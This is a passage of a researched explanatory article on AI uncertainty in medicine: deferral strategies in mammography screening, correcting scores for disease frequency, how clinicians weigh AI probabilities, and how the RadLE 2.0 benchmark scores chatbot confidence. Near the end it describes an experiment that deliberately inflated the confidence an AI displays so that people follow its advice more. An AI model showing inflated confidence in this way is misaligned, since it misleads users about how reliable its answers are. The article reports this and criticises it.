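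*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* compares eight measures of uncertainty, some based on repeated runs and some on the probability of malignancy itself. It reports that with three of them, the software could decide some cases alone without worse results. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy for the most suspicious region in the images, which is highest when that probability is 50%.

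The data came from one Dutch screening unit and covered 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women. The researchers used half of the examinations to find the thresholds that sent the fewest to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women. With those thresholds, radiologists would have read 61.9% of the other half. The strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for double reading. The software alone would have recalled 52.8 women per 1,000 at a threshold chosen to find about as many cancers.

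The software separated women with cancer from the others much better when its predictions were certain (AUROC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87). Among the certain cases, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison rests on only about 80 cancers. Among the uncertain cases, radiologists had higher sensitivity than the software at the same specificity.

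Uncertain examinations were no more likely to show cancer than certain ones (8.6 and 9.8 per 1,000), so the uncertainty measure did more than pick out suspicious images. The software gave two women with invasive cancer scores of 40 and 44 out of 100, too low for a recall, but classed both scores as uncertain, so radiologists would have read their mammograms. It classed a third woman's score of 30 as certain and would have missed her cancer, an early form confined to the milk ducts. This was the only cancer detected by double reading that the strategy would have missed through a confident error.

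The results do not clearly show that certainty has to be measured separately from the probability of malignancy. The best-performing uncertainty measure was an entropy computed from such a probability, and more elaborate measures did no better. The researchers also tested a strategy without an uncertainty measure, in which radiologists read only the examinations with the highest scores. The radiologists had to read 91.1% of all examinations to match double reading. But this strategy also prevents the software from recalling anyone by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of measuring uncertainty.

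Under the Dutch strategy, the software would make 19% of recalls without a radiologist, but most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. The researchers therefore suggest a variant, quoted in AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, in which the software decides alone only when the probability of cancer is low and the certainty is high.

### Use at twelve German sites

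CoDoC and the Dutch strategy were tested in simulations on stored images. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software that 119 radiologists used in their daily work between July 2021 and February 2023.

The software, Vara MG, uses separate models for two tasks. One identifies examinations that are very unlikely to show cancer and labels them "normal" in the radiologist's list. The other identifies highly suspicious examinations and serves as a safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the model does, an alert marks the region and prompts the radiologist to look again. The remaining examinations get no label. The developers used earlier German data to set the thresholds so that about 60% of examinations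 would be labelled normal and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. This fixes the share of examinations in each group and does not require the scores to be calibrated probabilities.

Radiologists still read every mammogram, including those the software labelled normal. They could choose whether to use the software for each examination, and 260,739 women had at least one reader who used it. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 per 1,000 in the group without the software, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 per 1,000 without it.

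The safety net accounts for many of the extra cancers detected. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result. The "normal" label also appears to have been rarely wrong so far. Among the 154,891 examinations with that label in the software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 examinations.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This calculation subtracts only cancers that radiologists found. Cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed will appear later as interval cancers, and the study had not yet followed the women long enough to count them.

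The study was not randomised, and the radiologists' choices seriously biased the comparison. Some used the software to read the examinations labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to be in either group. The correction matters most for recalls, because the software group's unadjusted recall rate was higher, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but these results depend more on the statistical model than those of a randomised trial would.

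The additional cancers found included 0.6 cases per 1,000 women of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have caused harm, so higher detection is not purely a benefit.

### Trials reported in 2026

A randomised trial in Sweden avoids the problem of radiologists choosing when to use the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could also use the software's marks on the images.

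Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The 12% in AusDoc's headline comes from the ratio of these rates, 0.88, but the ratio's confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers did not become much more common, but it does not show whether they became rarer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists did 44% less reading with the software.

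A Spanish trial of 31,301 women let software clear low-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that the researchers applied both this strategy and ordinary double reading to the same women. The new strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the strategy failed the trial's test of being no worse than double reading on that measure. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% of women with double reading and 5.5% with the new strategy. Recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles.

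### Correcting for how common the disease is

A threshold that suits one programme may be wrong where cancer is rarer. Developers often use data with a high share of cancers, because a random sample of screened women contains so few. Suppose a model is calibrated on a set in which half the women have cancer, and a hospital uses it where 0.8% do. If women with cancer still receive the same spread of scores as before, and likewise women without it, Bayes' rule gives the correction

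new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer in the new population) / (odds of cancer in the old one)

A score of 90% means odds of 9. The odds of cancer are 1 in the old set and 0.008/0.992, or 0.0081, in the new population. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 0.0081, or 0.073, which is a probability of about 7%.

Counting women gives the same answer. Suppose 9% of women with cancer and 1% of women without it receive this score, so that 90% of the women with the score in the old set have cancer. Among 100,000 screened women, 800 have cancer, and 72 of them receive the score. Of the 99,200 women without cancer, 992 receive it. So 72 of the 1,064 women with the score, or 6.8%, have cancer.

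| Probability from the model calibrated on half cancers | Correct probability where 0.8% have cancer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 6.8% |
| 99% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

The correction subtracts 4.8 from every log-odds. Temperature scaling cannot do this, because with two classes it always leaves 50% at 50%.

A hospital that recalls women whose cancer risk is above 1% would need to set its threshold on the uncorrected score at 56%. If it set the threshold at 1% instead, it would recall women whose risk was as low as about 1 in 12,000.

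Correcting the probabilities before computing entropy would also change which women an entropy rule defers, because the rule treats 50% as the most uncertain value. For the model in the example, an uncorrected score of 50% means a real risk of 0.8%, and a real risk of 50% corresponds to an uncorrected score of 99.2%. CoDoC estimates its distributions separately for women with and without cancer, so a change in cancer frequency alone leaves its deferral ranges the same, but it changes the trade-off that λ represents. With λ at 0.5, one missed cancer counts as much as 124 false alarms where 0.8% of women have cancer, and as much as about 62 where 1.6% do. A hospital that wants to keep the same trade-off has to choose a new λ.

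The hospital must also decide which cancers to count. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied 115,973 British women. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of them, but 1.7% had a diagnosis within 39 months. The model's 90% estimate becomes 7% if the hospital uses the first frequency and 13% if it uses the second.

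The formula fails if the images themselves differ from those in screening. A set in which half the cases are cancers may contain larger tumours than screening usually finds, or its images may come from different machines. The hospital then needs local cases with known outcomes to recalibrate the scores.

### Whether the results carry over to practice

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the CoDoC study as purely theoretical because it used historic data. In such data, a woman flagged only by the software was not recalled, so any cancer she had may have gone undiagnosed. Following women for 39 months, as in the English data, reduces this uncertainty. In the German study and the trials, radiologists could act on the software's findings, so many of the women flagged only by the software had further tests.

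Stored data sets may also leave out images that the software cannot process. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the software excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received. If CoDoC had to send the same share of cases to ordinary double reading and otherwise performed as before, the average number of readings per case would rise from 0.7 to about 0.85, and the saving would fall from 67% to 60%.

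Radiologists may also behave differently once software has removed the easy cases, but CoDoC and the Dutch strategy reuse decisions that radiologists made while reading the full range of mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old examinations, half of them from women with cancer. The original radiologists had achieved a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The new readers, working without software, achieved a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. The researchers think the new readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it.

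This experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in screening. The new readers had no earlier images for comparison, which may also have increased false alarms. In addition, when software removes the easy cases, far fewer than half of those left are cancers. In the German study, examinations not labelled normal had about 14 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 overall. In the Dutch study, cancer was about as common in the deferred cases as in the rest. A smaller shift in behaviour could still occur and might have contributed to the extra recalls in the Spanish trial, but radiologists there also saw the software's findings, so the trial cannot separate the two effects.

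Thresholds can also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software in the background at 12 London sites, without affecting care, using thresholds based on images from about 2016. The software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. It still separated women with cancer from the others as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem was mainly the threshold. Newer machines may be part of the reason. In the older images, the software recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those X-rayed on its predecessor.

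After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the software's recall rate fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second. They aimed for a rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, which was 4.7% at both services in this period, so the second service was still well above the target. They used recall rates because the women's outcomes were not yet known, but a normal recall rate does not show that the software is recalling the right women. Kelly and colleagues also found that the scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and suggested that a separate calibration model might make it easier to set thresholds consistently across sites.

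Ciurescu and colleagues likewise recommend local testing. They combined 14 studies of software working alone and found an average AUROC of 0.89, but estimated that the AUROC in a new programme could plausibly fall between 0.73 and 0.96.

Local testing is slow because cancer is rare. Kelly and colleagues' London test ran for about two months and included 9,266 women, of whom only 73 had cancer detected at screening. Errors among examinations that software clears alone are rarer still. At the rate in the German study, 10,000 examinations labelled normal would contain about 1.3 cancers that radiologists could find. If the software missed three times as many, there would be about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If nobody read these examinations, the missed cancers would go unnoticed until they appeared as interval cancers or at the next screening. A programme could have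 radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but even at the tripled rate, a one-in-ten sample would contain fewer than one such cancer on average.

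## Doctors who are shown a model's confidence

Screening software can decide some mammograms by itself, but in most other medical uses a doctor makes every decision and receives the model's output as advice. The doctor must then use judgement to combine the model's estimate with their own, whereas a speech recogniser combines estimates with a formula.

### What an ideal combiner would do

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients. A doctor looks at a chest X-ray and thinks there is a 40% chance that this patient has it, and a calibrated model gives 30%. Splitting the difference at 35% seems reasonable, but the right answer depends on how often the model gives 30% to patients with and without the disease *among those whom this doctor puts at 40%*. With odds in place of probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

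new odds = doctor's odds × P(model gives 30% | disease, doctor at 40%) / P(model gives 30% | no disease, doctor at 40%)

If the model's evidence is independent of the doctor's, the doctor should multiply their own odds by the ratio of the model's odds to the odds based on the disease's frequency. For example, if the model's estimate is 30% (odds of 0.43) and the disease's frequency is 10% (odds of 0.11), the ratio is 3.9, and a doctor whose own estimate was 40% should raise it to 72%.

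But the doctor and the model look at the same image and may both react to the same shadow. The model might then usually give more than 30% to patients whom the doctor puts at 40%. Suppose that, among these patients, it gives an estimate of 30% to 10% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it. The ratio of these two rates is 0.5, so the doctor should halve the odds of disease, which lowers the estimate from 40% to 25%. The same number from the same calibrated model can therefore be a reason to raise the doctor's estimate or to lower it. As with averaged forecasts, calibration alone does not show how much the evidence behind the two estimates overlaps.

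A doctor who knew these frequencies could not do worse on average with the model's number than without it. If doctors do worse, they are making a mistake in how they combine the model's estimate with their own.

### Radiologists with AI probabilities for chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with this ideal. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a network that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several findings. Radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use.

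Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Because radiologists in the last two groups read each patient more than once, their estimates for the same patient can be compared across conditions. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so accuracy means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

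The AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its probability with a radiologist's raised the AUROC to 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's on average, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

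The average effect was flat because gains and losses offset each other. The AI's probability helped when it was close to 0 and hurt when it was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula with two weights:

log-odds of final estimate = b · (evidence from the AI) + d · (log-odds of own estimate)

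The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the fraction in Bayes' rule above. An ideal combiner has b = d = 1 and computes the fraction separately for each level of their own suspicion. Someone with b above d shows *automation bias*, giving the AI too much weight relative to their own reading, and someone with b below d shows *automation neglect*. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it computed the fraction as if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's. So the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight and also ignored the overlap between its evidence and theirs. In the invented example, a radiologist with these weights would raise their estimate from 40% to 50%, whereas the ideal combiner would lower it to 25%.

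Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who only underweights the AI, and otherwise combines correctly, is never worse off with it, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap, however, can reverse the direction. This applied to 22.5% of the readings, where the AI's help raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap still gave the right direction without overshooting, and the average error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where overshooting was possible, it rose by 0.032. Across all the readings, these changes nearly cancel out.

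The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misjudged the AI's quality. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data alongside a new experiment, also finds that people underweight the AI, and its estimates suggest that they give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. Radiologists' beliefs about their own accuracy may matter too. In a replication by Martin (2026), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, those whose beliefs were better calibrated gained more from the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy were poor predictors of who would gain.

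*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a general model of the same two mistakes, in which a worker's trust in the AI and allowance for overlap can each vary. It derives which combinations of AI capability and overlap make assistance helpful, which make it harmful, and which mean the AI should decide alone.

### Why dividing the cases may be better than sharing them

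Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's probability. When that probability is close to 0, seeing it improves radiologists' performance, but the AI alone does better still and takes none of their time. When the probability is in the middle range, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its probability.

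For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best division of work between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a miss, assuming that a reading costs $10 and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost all cases alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. If radiologists combined that probability with their own judgment ideally, showing it to them would be the best choice in many more cases once a miss cost over $100.

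The recommendation therefore depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. The radiologists had seen written instructions, a video and fifty example cases, and the researchers say that better training or longer experience might improve how they use the AI. The analysis also treats one finding at a time and assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew that the AI had kept the easy cases. The experiment with mammogram readers by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate model would probably shift the balance further towards the AI.

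### When trust improves but accuracy does not

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared an AI's answers with and without its confidence, which the radiologists' experiment did not do. The participants were 72 online workers, who predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts about them, such as age and occupation. They practised on 20 people with feedback. For 40 more, they first answered alone and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's well-calibrated confidence, given as the number of times out of ten that it is right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence, to include enough cases where the AI was unsure. On these cases the AI was right 75% of the time and the participants, answering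 alone, 65%.

Participants who did not see the AI's confidence adopted its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it adopted the answer much more often when confidence was above 80%, as they should, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants were less accurate than the AI even where it was least confident, so relying on their own judgement in those cases did not help. Where the AI was confident, they usually agreed with it anyway. A cascade has the same problem when the second model performs poorly on the same inputs as the first. Zhang and colleagues expect more benefit where the participant and the AI have different knowledge. They had tried to create this difference by telling some participants the marital status of the person being assessed, which the AI lacked, but this made no clear difference to the outcome.

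In a smaller experiment, nine participants saw a chart in place of the AI's confidence. The chart showed how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction, but it did not help them tell good predictions from doubtful ones. Explanations failed even more clearly in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). People who saw an AI's answer reached an accuracy of 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying it. An explanation then made them more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. The more confident people were before they saw the AI's answer, the less likely they were to adopt it when it contradicted theirs.

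One could also just ask doctors to consider whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 written cases based on real patients' answers to a history-taking program. Each case came with the program's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the right one in half of the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of them also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on each list.

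The physicians who answered this question were right in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. The physicians' answers may explain why the question did not help. They said the right diagnosis was on the list in 151 of 200 cases, but it was there in only 100. When the list omitted it, they noticed only 36% of the time. The program gave no probabilities, so physicians had no information on which to base any adjustment of their trust.

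When physicians judged the list correctly, they diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. This does not show that better-calibrated trust improves diagnosis, because a physician who already recognises the disease can judge the list by checking whether the disease is on it.

### Relying too little and too much

The Japanese physicians trusted their program too much, while the radiologists in the chest X-ray study gave the AI too little weight. Both errors can occur in the same group. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist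 switched in only 139 of them. In 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist switched in 82 of them. The net gain was 57 right answers out of more than 5,000, or about 1%. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

Less experienced readers may gain more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents read mammograms alone, then read them again four weeks later with an AI's level of suspicion for each breast (none, low, medium or high). The residents changed their classification in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, the residents classed 72.0% as suspicious without the AI and 82.3% with it. Nobody reread the mammograms without the AI, so part of the improvement may come from reading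 them twice. The residents' confidence also rose more often than it fell, which is good only if their accuracy rises to match.

Over longer periods, it's hard to distinguish learning from automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, in ordinary clinical use. Radiologists' disagreement with the software fell sharply at first and then levelled off. They may have learned when it is right or stopped checking it. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. But when they overruled a negative result and diagnosed a clot, follow-up scans were more likely to support their decision than when they rejected a positive one.

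The failures above are not typical of published studies. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. Of the 87 that compared clinicians with and without AI, 76 reported positive outcomes. The reviewers warn against treating this proportion as an estimate of the benefit, because the studies measured very different things, often in controlled settings, and few followed patients' health. Results were more divided on how to present the AI's output. Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. In 22, the format mattered, and some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI.

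### Showing calibrated probabilities

Researchers disagree about what a doctor should see. The simplest option is the model's calibrated probability. Zhang and colleagues defend it by distinguishing between *calibrating* trust and *increasing* it. They argue that making people trust a poor model more is deceptive, and that the aim should be to help people tell when they can rely on the AI and when they cannot. A calibrated probability also lets each doctor apply a threshold based on the consequences of a false alarm and a miss. Zhang and colleagues concede that some people may not know how to interpret a number, especially in complex tasks.

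Acting on a model's calibrated confidence has been proven to be the best policy only for someone who has no other information, and a doctor has examined the patient. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibration may then not be enough. They call a decision-maker rational if higher confidence from the model, or stronger suspicion of their own, never makes them less willing to act. In infinitely many situations, no rational policy is the best one, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own suspicion is a sensible guide.

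In an invented example, a doctor suspects a disease weakly or strongly, and the model gives 40% or 60%. Each of the four combinations occurs in 100 patients, and the table shows how many patients in each group have the disease.

| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor suspects it weakly | 5 | 85 |
| Doctor suspects it strongly | 75 | 35 |

The model is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients in the first column and 120 of the 200 in the second have the disease. The doctor's suspicion is also a sensible guide, with 90 cases in the first row and 110 in the second. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the best policy is to treat the groups with 75 and 85 cases, which is right for 320 of the 400 patients. But a doctor with a strong suspicion would have to treat when the model gives 40% and not treat when it gives 60%, a rule hardly anyone would discover. The best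 a rational doctor can do is treat everyone except the group with 5 cases, which is right for 290 patients.

### Changing the number to suit the reader

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose *human-aligned* confidence. With b for the model's number and h for the doctor's own confidence that the disease is present, they require that

P(disease | b, h) ≤ P(disease | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

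The condition is that the disease must never become less likely when the doctor's confidence and the model's confidence each stay the same or rise. Some rational policy is then provably the best possible, and small violations of the condition make decisions only slightly worse. The condition holds if the model is calibrated separately within each level of the doctor's confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the doctor would first enter how strongly they suspect the disease, and the system would then show 5%, 85%, 75% or 35%. The doctor could treat whenever this number is above 50%.

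The researchers looked for evidence in existing data on four tasks, including recognising the city in a photograph. People who had seen the AI's advice did better than the AI alone on only one task, the one where the AI's confidence was best aligned with people's own confidence. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the researchers advise caution.

They later ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025). In a card game, 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They could revise their guess after seeing a perfectly calibrated AI's probability of red. The researchers controlled the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the misaligned group, the visible cards tended to be black if the pile had more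 red cards than the AI's probability implied, and red if it had fewer. Among people who started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group.

That comparison shows that alignment matters, but a hospital can't choose what its doctors see in a patient. It can only adjust the confidence the model reports, which helped much less in the game. Recalibrating the AI for each level of the players' confidence raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The researchers expect a larger effect with more data or finer confidence levels.

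Suitable data will be hard to get in medicine, because the method needs cases with known outcomes at every level of the doctor's confidence, and doctors differ in what they mean by a strong suspicion. The aligned number also already includes the doctor's first impression, so a radiologist who combined the two and ignored the overlap, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did, would count the same evidence twice.

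Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, change the number for a different reason. In their view, people do not use confidence as statistics says they should, so designers should optimise the person and the AI together. They first recorded how people responded to advice on the same four kinds of task. The advice came from averaging the answers of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. People changed their response only about half of the time. The researchers trained two small networks on these records, one to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and the other to predict by how much. They then searched for the displayed confidence that would make the simulated people's final answers best, using the formula

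displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αL + β)))

where L is the log-odds of the advised answer. The advised answer never changes. With α = 1 and β = 0 the confidence stays as it was, and with α = β = 1 a confidence of 60% becomes 80% and one of 90% becomes 96%. The search chose a large β, so that even doubtful advice appeared quite confident, presumably because people tended to ignore it otherwise.

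In the experiments that followed, 50 people per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggerating the confidence improved their final accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks in the United States. In Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and by 1.7 for recognising cities.

These gains depend on the advice being more accurate than the people. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time and the people alone 64% to 73%, so almost anything that made them follow it more often would have helped. Exaggerating confidence also makes wrong advice more persuasive. Of 100 answers with a true confidence of 60%, 40 are wrong, and with α = β = 1 those 40 would be shown with 80% confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use. They did not test it on clinicians, or for long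 enough for people to notice that the advice was less reliable than it appeared.

Exaggeration also could correct only one of the two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found, the low weight of 0.26 that doctors gave the AI. In the invented chest X-ray example, the doctor's estimate should fall from 40% to 25%, but it rises to 50% without exaggeration. Exaggerating enough to compensate fully for the low weight would raise it to 73%.

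### Showing a set of diagnoses or a record

A third answer is to show doctors something other than a probability for the current case, such as a prediction set, the kind of list that Dou and colleagues use to decide when a cascade should defer. For a patient with chest pain, the system might list a heart attack, a clot in the lung and an inflamed heart lining, with a guarantee that such lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients. A doctor can tell from a long list that the model is unsure. With the guarantee, the physicians in Sakamoto and colleagues' study would have known how often to expect the right diagnosis on the list, a rate they badly overestimated.

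However, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. If a dangerous disease affects 2% of them, the lists could omit it every time and still include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients overall. A doctor who trusts the lists would then be unlikely to consider the disease in patients who have it. The lists also don't help the doctor choose between the diagnoses on them, or decide whether one is probable enough to justify a risky treatment.

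Another option is to show doctors the model's record on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) argues for this based on a controlled study of 272 participants, which compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had done on earlier cases that resembled the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve their decisions. The participants did not report understanding the AI any better, and the researchers conclude that people learn when to rely on an AI more from seeing its results than from explanations. Doctors in a busy clinic might not respond the same way.

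A record of this kind can reveal errors that average out in a calibration test, such as those of the invented model B on easy and hard inputs. But someone has to decide which cases count as similar, and a narrow definition leaves few cases in the record. If a model is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of patient, a record of ten such patients will show six or fewer right answers about one time in eight. A doctor cannot tell from such a record whether the model performs poorly on these patients or the low score is due to chance.

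## Medical chatbots that state how sure they are

A patient who has a scan but no radiologist to read it can photograph the scan and ask a general-purpose chatbot for a diagnosis. The chatbot usually gives a probability only when asked, and writes it as text. Patients are less able than doctors to notice when a confident answer is wrong.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests chatbots on diagnosing radiology cases. Its first benchmark, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), contained 50 cases chosen to be hard enough to separate experts from novices. Radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, or 57% on average when it reasoned for longer. The benchmark measured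 accuracy, but not whether a model was more confident in its correct diagnoses than in its wrong ones.

### How RadLE 2.0 scores confidence

RadLE 2.0, released in July 2026, compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. For each case, the model or radiologist either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 (a guess) to 4, or answers "I don't know". Suvrankar Datta, who leads the lab behind RadLE, told ReachMD that a right diagnosis earns as many points as the stated confidence, and a wrong one loses as many. "I don't know" scores 0, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

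Let p be the probability that a diagnosis is right and s the stated confidence. The expected score is

p·s − (1 − p)·s = s(2p − 1)

On average, answering scores higher than abstaining when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 50%, and lower when p is below 50%. A model that is right half the time and always states a confidence of 4 gets 0 points, the same as a model that always answers "I don't know".

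The formula also gives the best expected score to the highest confidence whenever p is above 50%. Suppose a model gives 100 diagnoses, of which 60 are right. It scores 80 points if it states a confidence of 4 every time, but only 40 if it states 2, which is much closer to its actual accuracy. A model trained to maximize this score would use only 4 and "I don't know". The score therefore rewards a model for separating diagnoses that are more likely right than wrong from the rest, which is a coarser skill than calibration.

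A rule based on the Brier score would reward honest intermediate values. With c = s/4, it could award 2c − c² points for a right diagnosis and deduct c² for a wrong one. The expected score is then 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. On the same 100 diagnoses, full confidence would earn 20 points and half confidence would earn 35.

The 50% threshold also implies that a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm were four times the good, answering would be worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The higher threshold seems more sensible for a patient who might not see a doctor after being wrongly told that nothing is wrong.

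The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 (49%), and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758 (38%). Datta's description gives a maximum of 800 (200 cases at 4 points each), so the published scores evidently use a larger scale, perhaps 10 points per case. A model could score 38% by answering every case with full confidence and getting 69% right, or by getting 50% right and 12% wrong and abstaining on the rest.

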